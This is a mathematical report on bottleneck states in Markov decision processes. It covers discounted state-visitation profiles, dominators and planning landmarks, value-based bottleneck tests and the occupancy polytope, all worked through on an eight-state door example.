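# Bottleneck states in Markov decision processes and the state-visitation profiles they allow

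## Markov decision processes and state-visitation profiles

In a model of sequential choice, a bottleneck is a state that an agent must pass through to reach some part of its environment, or to do well by some goal. The usual example is a door between two rooms. An agent that starts in the first room can spend time in the second only by going through the door, and only after taking the steps needed to get there. In the models treated here, the reward an agent can collect depends entirely on which states it occupies, for how long and how soon, so a limit on where it can spend its time also limits what it can achieve, whatever its goal.

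### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It originated in operations research in the 1950s, and is now also used in ecology, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For each state s and action a, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′. This chance depends only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property after the mathematician Andrey Markov. The sets of states and actions are finite throughout.

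A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, either as a single action (a deterministic policy) or as a probability for each action (a stochastic policy). Once the policy is fixed, there are no more decisions to make. The policy and the transition probabilities then determine the probability of each next state.

A reward function R and a discount rate γ let us compare ways of acting. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects R(s) on every step it spends in s. The discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next step has a weight of 0.9, one two steps ahead has 0.81, and one seven steps ahead has a little under half. The arithmetic is the same whether discounting represents impatience or a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops after each step.

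*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a "rewardless MDP", which has only states, actions and transition probabilities. Keeping rewards separate helps because one can then vary the goal and see what changes while the environment, including its bottlenecks, stays the same.

### The state-visitation profile

Fix a policy and a start state. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent has some probability of being in each state. The state-visitation profile f adds these probabilities up over time, with the discount applied:

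f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and the sum runs over all times from 0 onwards. The entry f(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. Later visits count less, so f(s) is finite even if the agent stays in s forever. The profile lists f(s) for every state.

This object has several names. Turner and colleagues call it the "visit distribution", and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use "visitation frequency" for the version with one entry per state and action. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition above for the "occupancy measure", now the most common term.

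The entries of a profile always have the same total. To see this, add them up over states and change the order of the sums:

Σₛ f(s) = Σₛ Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s) = Σₜ γᵗ · Σₛ P(sₜ = s) = Σₜ γᵗ = 1/(1 − γ)

The third step holds because the agent is always in exactly one state, so the state probabilities at any one time sum to 1. The last step sums a geometric series. If S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, then γS = S − 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the total is 10.

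Every policy has the same total of 10 units of discounted time, so a policy that spends more of it in one state must spend less in the others. Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply each entry by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. If we draw a random time, choosing time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the scaled entry is the probability that the agent is in that state at that time. The unscaled version is more convenient here because its entries can be read directly as discounted visits.

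We can also calculate a profile without summing over infinitely many time steps. The entry for a state is 1 if the agent starts there and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the flow into the state. To find this flow, we multiply each state's entry by the probability of moving from it to the state in question, then add the results. Liu and Li call this relationship discounted flow conservation. For a fixed policy, it gives one linear equation per state, and these equations have a single solution.

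### Value as a dot product

The value of a policy from a given start is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects. Written out, with the sums reordered as before, it is

V = Σₜ γᵗ · Σₛ P(sₜ = s) · R(s) = Σₛ f(s) · R(s)

So the value is the dot product of the profile f with the list of rewards R. Each state's entry in f is multiplied by that state's reward, and the products are added. The profile incorporates the transition probabilities, the policy and the discount rate, while R alone specifies the goal.

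The best value an agent can get under R from a start state is the largest dot product of R with the profile of any policy from that state. The set of these profiles is all one needs to know about the environment to find the best value for any reward function on those states. If two environments with the same states allow the same profiles, an agent can achieve exactly the same value in both under any such reward. If a change to the environment removes a profile, any value the agent loses is due to that removal. A bottleneck therefore affects what an agent can achieve only by changing the set of profiles.

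Because the total discounted visitation is the same for every policy, adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ). Which policy is best therefore depends only on the differences in reward between states.

When rewards depend on actions as well as states, the profile needs one entry for each state-action pair. It works in the same way, and one can recover the policy from it. As Regan and Boutilier write, the probability of action a in state s is the entry for that pair divided by the sum of the entries for s. Finding a best policy is then equivalent to finding a best profile. The division fails only in states the agent never visits, where all the entries are zero, and the choice of action in those states does not affect the value from the given start.

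### The eight-state example

The calculations from here on use a small environment. Both the environment and the numbers calculated on it are new to this report. The agent starts in s0. It can go to h (home), which it can never leave, or take either of two corridors, u and v, to a door d. Three states, x, y and z, are behind the door. Each action leads to one next state with probability 1.

| State | Possible next states |
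|---|---|
| s0 | u, v, h |
| u | d |
| v | d |
| h | h |
| d | x, y |
| x | x |
| y | y, z |
| z | z |

The agent has three actions in s0, two in d, two in y and only one in every other state. There are therefore 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 deterministic policies, but only seven profiles from s0. The four policies that choose h share one profile, because an agent that goes home never reaches the door and so never acts at d or y. Likewise, an agent that goes to x never has to choose at y, so policies that differ only at y give it the same profile.

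| Course from s0 | Non-zero entries of the profile |
|---|---|
| h, stay | s0: 1, h: γ/(1 − γ) |
| u, d, x, stay | s0: 1, u: γ, d: γ², x: γ³/(1 − γ) |
| v, d, x, stay | s0: 1, v: γ, d: γ², x: γ³/(1 − γ) |
| u, d, y, stay | s0: 1, u: γ, d: γ², y: γ³/(1 − γ) |
| v, d, y, stay | s0: 1, v: γ, d: γ², y: γ³/(1 − γ) |
| u, d, y, z, stay | s0: 1, u: γ, d: γ², y: γ³, z: γ⁴/(1 − γ) |
| v, d, y, z, stay | s0: 1, v: γ, d: γ², y: γ³, z: γ⁴/(1 − γ) |

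In the first row with γ = 0.9, the agent is in s0 at time 0, which contributes 1, and in h at every later time, which contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9. The profile is 1 for s0, 9 for h and 0 elsewhere, which sums to the required 10.

In the second row, the agent goes through u to x. It is in s0 at time 0, in u at time 1, in d at time 2 and in x from time 3 onwards. The entries are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729/0.1 = 7.29, which again sum to 10. The flow equation gives the same value for x, whose inflow comes from the door d and from x itself: 0.9 × (0.81 + 7.29) = 7.29.

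Multiplying each of the seven lists by the rewards gives its value. Suppose x has reward 1, home has reward 0.5, corridor u has reward −1 and everything else has reward 0. Staying home has value 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Going through u to x has value 7.29 − 0.9 = 6.39, and going through v to x has value 7.29, the highest available. If the rewards change, the same lists can be multiplied by the new rewards.

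The set of profiles depends on the agent's current state. There are three profiles from d, one for each way of settling behind the door, and one from h, with 10 in the entry for h. Turner and colleagues use this set to formalize the options an agent has in a state.

Stochastic policies add profiles between those in the table. If the agent chooses h or u with equal probability in s0, and goes on to x after choosing u, its profile is the average of the two calculated above: 1 for s0, 4.5 for h, 0.45 for u, 0.405 for d and 3.645 for x.

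A profile also does not record which visits occur in the same run. Suppose one agent tosses a coin in s0 to choose between u and v, then another at the door d to choose between x and y, and stays in whichever it reaches. A second agent tosses only the first coin and remembers the result, going on to x if it came through u and to y if it came through v. Both have the profile 1 for s0, 0.45 for each corridor, 0.81 for d and 3.645 for each of x and y. They therefore have the same expected return under any reward on these states, although they behave differently. A goal such as "be in x, but only after coming through u" cannot be expressed as such a reward unless the modeller splits x into two states, one for each route.

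### Dominated and non-dominated profiles

Turner and colleagues call a profile dominated if it is not uniquely optimal for any reward function and discount rate, and some profiles are dominated. A profile is non-dominated if, for at least one reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other profile in the set they build from deterministic policies.

All seven profiles in the table are non-dominated. Staying home is best when the reward is 1 on h and 0 elsewhere. Each of the other courses is best when the reward is 1 on its corridor, 1 on the state where it ends, and 0 elsewhere. For example, with rewards on u and x and γ = 0.9, going by u to x earns 8.19, going by v to x earns 7.29, and going by u but settling elsewhere earns only the 0.9 for the corridor.

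An example of a dominated profile requires a different environment, one with a cycle. A simple one has two states, a and b, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Starting from a, the agent has three profiles, given here at γ = 0.9.

| Course from a | Entry for a | Entry for b |
|---|---|---|
| stay in a | 10 | 0 |
| move to b and stay | 1 | 9 |
| alternate between a and b | 5.26 | 4.74 |

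Alternating visits a at even times and b at odd times, which gives the entries 1/(1 − γ²) and γ/(1 − γ²). Staying in a is best if a has the higher reward, and moving to b and staying there is best if b does. If the two rewards are equal, all three courses tie, so alternating is never uniquely best.

The profile for alternating is a weighted average of the other two, with weight γ/(1 + γ), about 0.47, on staying in a and the rest on moving to b. Its value is the same weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Turner proves the general result in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which shows that a non-dominated profile is never a weighted average of others. The same argument applies to the coin-tossing policies in the eight-state example, so it is enough to list the deterministic policies.

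The thesis then denies the converse, that every dominated profile is an average of others. It gives the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) as a counterexample, claiming that the second, which is dominated, is not an average of the other two. This appears to be a mistake, since one sixth of the first plus five sixths of the third is exactly (0.5, 0.5). At a fixed discount rate, the converse holds for any finite set, because a profile that is not an average of the others is a corner of the polytope they span, and each corner is the only profile that maximises some reward function.

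Whether a profile is dominated depends on which other profiles are available. If an agent can no longer stay in b and must return to a, the only profiles left from a are staying in a and alternating between a and b. Only alternating visits b, so it is strictly best when b has a reward and a has none. The thesis shows that whenever a state has only two profiles, neither is dominated.

Earlier work used "non-dominated" more loosely. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) describe non-dominated policies as those that are optimal for some reward function. A policy that ties for best is optimal, so alternating would count as non-dominated because it ties when the rewards are equal. Every policy would count if the flat reward function were among those considered. This report uses the strict sense from here on.

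Turner and colleagues prove that for every reward function at least one of the best profiles is non-dominated, so a search for the maximum value can ignore the dominated profiles. This requires value to be a dot product. Milosevic and Scherf study goals that don't have this form, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, which some methods use to make an agent explore. For that goal, alternating between a and b is better than both of the other courses in the table.

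## What makes a state a bottleneck

In the eight-state example, the door d is an obvious bottleneck because an agent that starts in s0 cannot get to x, y or z without going through it. Researchers have turned this idea into several definitions, which give different results for other states and sometimes for d. Some definitions depend only on which states lead to which. Others also depend on the action the agent takes at the bottleneck, how many paths go through it, or the rewards.

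### States on every path

We can define a bottleneck from the layout alone by drawing the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and an arrow runs from s to s′ if some action in s has a positive probability of leading to s′. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for learning reusable skills, describes bottlenecks as small regions of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. In the strict version for a single state, b is a bottleneck between a start s0 and a target set X if every path from s0 to any state in X goes through b.

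Computer scientists call such a state a dominator. The term comes from the analysis of computer programs, where one instruction dominates another if the program cannot reach the second without running the first. This meaning is unrelated to dominated profiles. Every state dominates itself, and the start state dominates every state the agent can reach, so only the dominators in between are informative.

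The dominators of a state are the state itself and any dominators that all its predecessors share. The door d has two predecessors, the corridors u and v. The dominators of u are s0 and u, and those of v are s0 and v. Since u and v share only s0, the dominators of d are s0 and d. The second column below lists the dominators of each state, found in the same way. The third column lists the region behind each state, which the agent can no longer reach if we delete that state.

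| State | Its dominators | Region behind it |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | s0 | all other states |
| u | s0, u | none |
| v | s0, v | none |
| h | s0, h | none |
| d | s0, d | x, y, z |
| x | s0, d, x | none |
| y | s0, d, y | z |
| z | s0, d, y, z | none |

Whether a state is a strict bottleneck depends on the target. For {x, y, z}, the only strict bottleneck apart from the start is d. For {z} alone, y is also a strict bottleneck. For {h, x}, there is none apart from the start, since the agent can enter that set through h without passing through the door. The target X must also be reachable, because if no path leads to X, every state vacuously lies on every path to X.

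A related idea from graph theory is the cut vertex, a node whose removal splits an undirected graph into separate pieces. If we ignore the directions of the arrows in the example, the cut vertices are s0, d and y, exactly the states that the agent must pass through to reach some other state. If the agent can reach every state, any cut vertex other than the start is a strict bottleneck for at least one other state, because removing it leaves a piece that does not contain the start, and every path from the start into that piece goes through it.

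The converse fails when some routes are one-way. Suppose x and z each had an extra action leading back to s0. The agent would still have to go through the door to reach x, y or z for the first time, so d would still dominate all three. But if we ignore directions, the return routes connect x and z to s0, and y to s0 through z. Removing d would no longer split the graph, so d would not be a cut vertex, and a search for cut vertices in the undirected graph would miss this bottleneck.

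### Sets of states and planning landmarks

Neither corridor is a strict bottleneck, but every path from s0 to the door goes through one or the other, so the set {u, v} is called a cut set. By Menger's theorem (1927), the smallest cut set between two states with no direct link has as many members as the largest collection of paths between them that share no intermediate state. Two such paths run from s0 to d, so it takes two states to block them. Any two paths from s0 to x share the door, so one state is enough. A strict bottleneck therefore exists between two states with no direct link whenever there is no second, fully independent route.

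Automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, has a similar concept called a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. In their setting, a state is a set of facts, and each action requires some facts to be true beforehand and makes some facts true and others false. In one of their examples, block D starts on block C, and the goal requires C to be on block A. Every solution must include a point at which nothing is on C, because C cannot be picked up while another block is on it.

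A fact can hold in many states, so a landmark corresponds to the set of states where the fact is true. Every path from the start to the goal must pass through this set. If the fact is "the agent is at the door" and only one state fits it, that state is a dominator. Facts that hold at the start or in the goal are always landmarks, and every fact is a landmark if the task has no solution, which matches the trivial cases for dominators.

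The two corridors also have a counterpart in planning. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a delivery task in which a box has to travel by air and two planes are available. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, but "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is one, called a disjunctive landmark.

Checking whether a fact is a landmark can be much harder than checking whether a state is a dominator. If the graph is written out, we can check for a dominator by deleting the state and searching for another path to the target, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. A planning task lists only facts and actions, and the graph it describes can be far larger than the list, since 50 yes-or-no facts allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete,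 which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the task. Planners therefore use approximate methods that can miss landmarks.

Classical planning assumes that each action has one certain outcome. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) extends landmarks to MDPs by requiring the condition to hold at some point in every goal-reaching run of every policy. It also shows how to find landmarks with classical methods by replacing each action that has several possible outcomes with several actions, one for each outcome, so that the agent can choose the outcome. Any landmark of this simplified task is also a landmark of the original, because for every goal-reaching run of a policy there is a plan in the simplified task that visits the same states.

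The converse holds too. If some plan in the simplified task reaches the goal without meeting the condition, we can cut out any loops so that it visits each state at most once. A policy can then choose the action behind each step, and it will follow the same path with positive probability. So in determining which states are strict bottlenecks, it matters only whether each transition probability is zero.

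Some papers instead define bottlenecks relative to a particular policy. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) uses "strategy landmark" for a state, or cluster of states, that all the recorded runs of one strategy pass through. *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) divides an environment at a set of bottlenecks that typically depends on the policy, and groups together the remaining states that are connected by paths avoiding the set. If every run of a policy goes through u to reach x, u is a landmark of that policy, even if the environment allows other routes to x. To find what limits the whole set of profiles, we therefore have to consider every policy.

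### A specific action at the bottleneck

An agent can go through the door and still not reach z, because it also has to turn towards y. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes the action in its definition of a bottleneck (Definition F.74). A state s′ is a bottleneck for X via action a if an agent starting from s can reach the states of X with positive probability, but only by taking a, or an equivalent action, at s′. Actions are equivalent if choosing between them makes no difference to where the agent goes.

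In the example, d is a bottleneck for {x} via the move to x, and for {y, z} via the move to y. It is not a bottleneck for {x, y, z} via any single action, since neither move leads to all three. The state s0 is a bottleneck for {h} via the move to h, but not for {d}, because the moves to u and to v both lead to d.

This definition is more demanding than the strict one. If the agent can reach X only by taking a particular action at s′, every path to X goes through s′, so s′ is a strict bottleneck. But a strict bottleneck doesn't meet this definition if more than one action there can lead to X. Suppose the agent can try to get from d to x by pushing, which works nine times in ten, or by pulling, which works half the time, and it stays at d when it fails. Then d still dominates x, but it is not a bottleneck for x via either action.

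One lemma by Turner and colleagues treats two actions at s′ together. It assumes that the agent can reach every state that may follow either action, but only by taking one of the two at s′. For the two moves at d, those states are {x, y, z}, so the condition identifies the door as a bottleneck for the whole region, as the strict definition does. Turner uses a version with any number of actions to separate what an agent does before a bottleneck from what it does afterwards.

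These combined conditions fit one-way bottlenecks. If the agent could return from x to s0, the states that may follow the move to x would include s0. The condition would then fail, because the agent is in s0 before it has ever acted at the door. Definition F.74 avoids this problem because we can choose X = {x}, and d is a bottleneck for {x} via the move to x even if the agent can return.

### States that many paths share

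A state is no longer a strict bottleneck if there is even one unlikely route around it. Suppose an agent in corridor u had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling through a weak wall into x. The door would no longer dominate x, although almost every run that ended in x would still have gone through it.

A graded definition avoids this. Klissarov and colleagues also describe bottlenecks as states where many paths coincide. These states tend to lie between parts of the graph that are densely connected internally but only loosely connected to each other. On this view, a state can be more or less of a bottleneck, and most of the detection methods they review calculate a score, such as how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states.

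The result depends on what one counts. Of the seven courses from s0 in the example, six go through d and three go through each corridor. If the agent chooses among its actions with equal probability, it reaches d in two runs out of three and each corridor in one out of three. If there were nine more states like h, each reachable from s0 and impossible to leave, the same agent would reach d in only one run out of six, although d would still be the only way to x, y and z. A state can therefore score low just because the agent has many other places to go.

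High scores can also be misleading. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) argues that methods based on visits and graph structure can pick out states that are not critical to success, for instance where an agent can retrace its steps after a wrong action. The paper instead identifies critical states by how much the expected return varies between the actions available in each state.

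That measure picks out states where the agent's choice matters, and these may differ from the states it has to visit. Let x and y both have reward 1 and h have reward 0.5, with γ = 0.9. At the door d, going to x or y and staying there is worth 9 either way, so the variance is zero. But the agent still needs to go through d, because it gets 7.29 from the start if it does and only 4.5 if it stays home.

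### Bottlenecks for high value

Whether an agent needs a state to achieve high value depends on the reward function and discount rate as well as the transition graph. Let V* be the best value from the start. A state b is a bottleneck for high value, with margin ε, if every policy with a value of at least V* − ε has a positive probability of visiting b. Equivalently, the best policy that avoids b has a value below V* − ε.

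With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on x, 0.5 on h and 0 elsewhere, the values to compare are, as before, 7.29 through the door and 4.5 at home. The door is therefore a bottleneck for high value for any margin below 2.79. With a margin of 3, staying home is good enough, so the door isn't needed. If the reward on h is raised to 0.9, staying home is worth 8.1, which is more than 7.29, so the best policy avoids the door. The graph is the same in both cases, and d remains a strict bottleneck for {x, y, z}.

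The two routes are equally good when the reward at h is γ², or 0.81, because the agent reaches h two steps earlier than x. This break-even reward rises with γ. At γ = 0.99, with the reward at h still 0.9, going to h has value 89.1 and going to x has value 97.03, so the agent must again go through the door to get the higher value.

A state can be a bottleneck for high value without being a strict bottleneck for any other state. If the reward is 1 at u and x and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, then going to x through u is worth 0.9 more than going through v, the next best route. Any policy whose value is less than 0.9 below the best must therefore use u at least some of the time. But the agent can also reach every state behind u through v.

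A positive probability of visiting b may be very small. If the agent mixes staying home with going to x, a slightly lower value permits a slightly lower probability of using the door. The following test, which is original to this report, is more useful because it gives a minimum for how much a policy with a given value must use b.

Let T be the time at which the agent first arrives at b, and let D, the expected discount at first arrival, be the expected value of γᵀ, counted as 0 in runs where the agent never arrives. D is larger when the agent is more likely to reach b or gets there sooner. An agent that always goes straight to the door arrives at time 2, so D is 0.81. If it does this half the time and otherwise stays home, D is 0.405.

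Suppose we replace b with an exit, where the agent receives a single reward L and the process ends. Let W be the best value from the start in this changed environment, and let V*(b) be the best value from b in the original one. For any policy with value V, let A be the part of that value it earns before reaching b.

1. After reaching b, the policy earns at most V*(b), which the start discounts by γᵀ. So V ≤ A + D · V*(b).
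2. In the changed environment, following the same policy as far as the exit earns A + D · L, which cannot exceed the best value there. So A ≤ W − D · L.
3. Substituting this into the first inequality gives V ≤ W + D · (V*(b) − L).

For any L below V*(b), we can rearrange this to

D ≥ (V − W) / (V*(b) − L)

In the example with h worth 0.5, the best value from the door is 9. With L = 0, the exit is worth nothing, so W is 4.5, the value of staying home. A policy that achieves the best value, 7.29, must therefore have D of at least (7.29 − 4.5)/9 = 0.31. This bound is correct but weak, since the actual D is 0.81.

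A larger exit reward L gives a better bound. The exit is two steps away, so it is worth 0.81L from the start, which equals the value of home when L is about 5.56. At that reward, W is still about 4.5 and the bound is 2.79/3.44 = 0.81, which matches the exact figure. The last column of the table shows the bound for a policy slightly worse than the best.

| Payment L | W | Least D for value 7.29 | Least D for value 7 |
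|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5.56 | 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 6.48 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

We can check the bound for a value of 7 with an agent that goes to x with probability p and otherwise stays home. Its value is 7.29p + 4.5(1 − p), which equals 7 when p is about 0.896, and D is then 0.81 × 0.896 = 0.73. No policy with that value uses the door less, so the bound at L = 5.56 is again exact. A larger L weakens the bound, because the exit then becomes more attractive than home and raises W.

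When the reward on h is raised to 0.9, W is at least 8.1 for every L. The best policy also has a value of 8.1, so the bound is never above zero. This is correct because the agent can achieve the best value without the door.

An exit value of 0 has no special meaning. If we add a constant to every reward, the exit value must rise by as much as the state values to keep the bound unchanged. At γ = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to every reward raises an exit value of 0 to 10.

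### How the description of states changes the answer

All these definitions assume a fixed list of states, but the same environment can be described with different lists. Suppose the agent's state at the door also includes which corridor it came through. Then d becomes two states, d-from-u and d-from-v, each leading to x or y as before. Neither lies on every path to x, since the agent can use the other corridor. The start is now the only strict bottleneck for {x, y, z}, although the agent can do exactly what it could before.

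Recording more information in the state can also create bottlenecks. If x, y and z also include which corridor the agent took, each splits into two copies, and the agent can reach the u-copies only through u. The corridor u is now a strict bottleneck for the u-copies of x, y, z and the door. If a state contains the agent's full history, the agent can reach it in only one way, so every earlier state on that route is a strict bottleneck for it. Merging states can create bottlenecks as well. If we merge both corridors into a single state, "in a corridor", every path to the door passes through that state.

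Splitting is easier to handle if we look for cut sets instead of single states. The two versions of d together form a cut set for {x, y, z}, and "the agent is at the door" is a planning landmark in either description. The value test also works for a set if we turn every state in the set into an exit with reward L and replace V*(b) with the highest V* among those states. For the two versions of the door, this gives 0.81, as before. The graph alone does not determine which states belong together, so someone still has to decide.

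One can object that the results then depend on arbitrary modelling choices. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a post by Turner, quotes a version of this objection from the commenter ofer. It concerned POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent can do from a state on average over many reward functions. In ofer's example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's text in the state. The graph then becomes a tree in which every history leads to a different state, and POWER is equal at every state. Every state in the tree would also be a strict bottleneck for the states that come after it.

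Turner replies that the modeller is not free to choose the MDP. The way the agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the way the environment responds, determines the MDP, provided that the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action. He gives the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. A critic might claim that being caught by the red ghost is an enormous number of different end states. This would make being caught attractive under many reward functions, because the agent would have so many end states to choose between. Turner treats the critic's claim as a factual one about how the agent's inputs encode the game, and he considers it false.

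On this account, whether d is one state or two depends on the agent. A robot whose only input is a camera may see the same image at the door whichever corridor it used, in which case d is one state. Adding a log of the robot's route makes d two states. The reply works well against someone who splits states on paper to get a different result for an existing agent. It is weaker before the agent exists, because designers choose the encoding, and two reasonable designs for the same building can have different strict bottlenecks. One would then have to work out the bottlenecks for each encoding the designers might use.

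The condition about observations also matters. If the door opens only when the robot has picked up a key, and the camera does not show whether it has the key, the current image and action are not enough to predict the next image. The images alone therefore cannot serve as the states of an MDP, and the modeler has to include in the state whether the robot has the key. Being at the door with the key and being there without it are then different states, and the robot can pass through to the rooms beyond only from the first.

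## How much time an agent can spend beyond a bottleneck

The time an agent can spend beyond a strict bottleneck depends on how soon it gets through and whether it comes back. We can calculate the limit from the flow equations, which every state-visitation profile satisfies.

### The flow equations and the occupancy polytope

It helps to record actions as well as states. Let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent is in s and takes action a, so that f(s) is the sum of f(s, a) over the actions in s. Then for every state s

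f(s) = start(s) + γ · Σ f(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

where start(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over every state s′ and action a′. Each arrival comes one step later than the visit it came from, which accounts for the factor γ.

We used these equations earlier to calculate the profile of a fixed policy. The policy doesn't appear in this form of the equations, so they apply to all policies. The eight-state example has 12 state-action pairs and 8 equations, which leaves four quantities free. Two set how the agent splits between u, v and h at the start, one sets how it divides its visits to the door d between x and y, and one sets how it divides its visits to y between staying and leaving.

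The solutions without negative entries form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a polygon but usually in more dimensions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) states that this polytope is exactly the set of achievable profiles. Dividing f(s, a) by f(s) recovers a policy that produces a given solution f.

The best policy can be found by solving a linear program that maximises the dot product of the profile with the rewards, subject to the flow equations. The standard textbook treatment is section 6.9 of Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes*, and the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* list its main results. Further conditions, such as a minimum time in some state, are easy to add to the program. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers problems with such conditions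 in detail.

### Why the corners come from deterministic policies

A corner of the polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of two other points in it. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that when profiles have one entry per state-action pair, the corners are exactly the profiles of deterministic policies.

The profile of a deterministic policy is a corner. Suppose it were an average of two other profiles. Since no entry can be negative, both must be zero wherever it is zero. The policies that produce them would therefore take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three profiles would be identical.

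Conversely, for any corner, some reward function on state-action pairs makes that corner the only best profile. Every reward function has a best policy that is deterministic, because the agent loses nothing by always taking the same highest-valued action in each state. The corner must therefore be that policy's profile.

This is consistent with the earlier two-state environment, where alternating between a and b was deterministic but its profile was an average of two others, because those profiles had one entry per state. With one entry per state-action pair, alternating cannot be an average of the other two courses, since its entry for "move from b" is 4.74 and theirs are zero. Adding up the actions in each state discards that entry and flattens the polytope, which can put a corner between other points.

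*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) has a more extreme case. The agent lands at random in one of m states, where it chooses to collect 0 or 1. The paper sets the landing probabilities so that each of the 2ᵐ deterministic policies has a different expected total. These totals all lie on a line segment, so with m = 10 there are 1,024 policies but only two corners, which are the ends of the segment.

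### Why memory adds no profiles

The policies so far choose an action based only on the current state. An agent with memory could also consider where it has been or how long it has waited, but it can't achieve any new profiles by doing so.

The entries f(s, a) of any policy with memory satisfy the flow equations, because the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. They also satisfy the equations for the fixed, memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a)/f(s). Those equations have only one solution, which Milosevic and Scherf write using the inverse of I − γP, where P is the matrix of the memoryless policy's transition probabilities. Both policies therefore have the same profile. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) also gives the result for infinite state spaces and cites Borkar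 (1988) for the proof.

Suppose an agent in the example goes to y, stays for one extra step and then leaves for z. It needs memory to do this, since it acts differently on two consecutive visits to the same state. At γ = 0.9, it is in y at times 3 and 4 and in z from time 5, so its profile has entries of 1.385 for y and 5.905 for z. The visit at time 3, after which it stays, contributes 0.729 to the entry for y, and the visit at time 4, after which it leaves, contributes 0.656. A memoryless agent that stays with probability 0.729/1.385 = 0.526 on each visit has the same profile, although it may leave y at once or stay for a long time.

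### How the polytope depends on the start

Each start state has its own polytope. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this polytope with a quantity called potential empowerment. Suppose the agent picks a policy and an observer sees only which state it occupies at a random time, drawn with the discount weights. Potential empowerment is the most information, in bits, that this observation can give about which policy the agent picked. The paper proves that it equals the radius of the polytope, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

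Ji and colleagues also calculate potential empowerment in grids where a door connects two rooms. At γ = 0.5, it is high at the door and in the middle of each room. At γ = 0.95, the locations of the high values depend on where the door is. They conclude that bottleneck states have high potential empowerment. The evidence for this comes from the grids, where an agent at the door can enter either room, because the lemma titled with this conclusion is a formula that holds for any state.

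The result is reversed in the eight-state example, which has a one-way door. By our calculation, potential empowerment at γ = 0.9 is 1.59 bits at s0 and 1.29 bits at d, because an agent at the door can no longer go home. As γ approaches 1, the values approach 2 bits at s0 and 1.58 bits at d. These limits are log₂ 4 and log₂ 3, because the agent can settle in four states from s0 and three from d.

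### The limit on visits behind a strict bottleneck

We can find how much time the agent can spend in a particular region by adding up the flow equations over that region, which the radius of the polytope doesn't show. We derive the result here rather than taking it from a published source.

Let B be the region behind a strict bottleneck b, and let f(B) be the sum of the entries for its states. Let G be the expected discounted number of steps from b into B. Each visit to b contributes to G in proportion to the chance that the chosen action leads into B. Let L be the expected discounted number of steps out of B, whether back to b or to some other state.

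1. Add the flow equations for all the states in B. The left-hand side is f(B). The agent doesn't start in B, so the start terms are zero.
2. The agent can enter B only from b. If it could enter from some other state that it can reach without b, there would be a route into B that avoids b.
3. The remaining inflow comes from steps that begin and end inside B. These total f(B) − L, since every visit to B is followed by either a step that stays in B or one that leaves.
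4. So f(B) = γ · (G + f(B) − L), and solving for f(B) gives

f(B) = γ/(1 − γ) · (G − L)

Since G is at most f(b) and L is at least zero,

f(B) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · f(b)

At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so each step through the bottleneck gives the agent at most 9 discounted visits beyond it, counted from the moment it leaves b. In the example, an agent that goes straight to the door has f(d) = 0.81. Every action at the door takes the agent through it, and the agent never comes back, so it makes exactly 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 discounted visits beyond the door, as the table of profiles showed.

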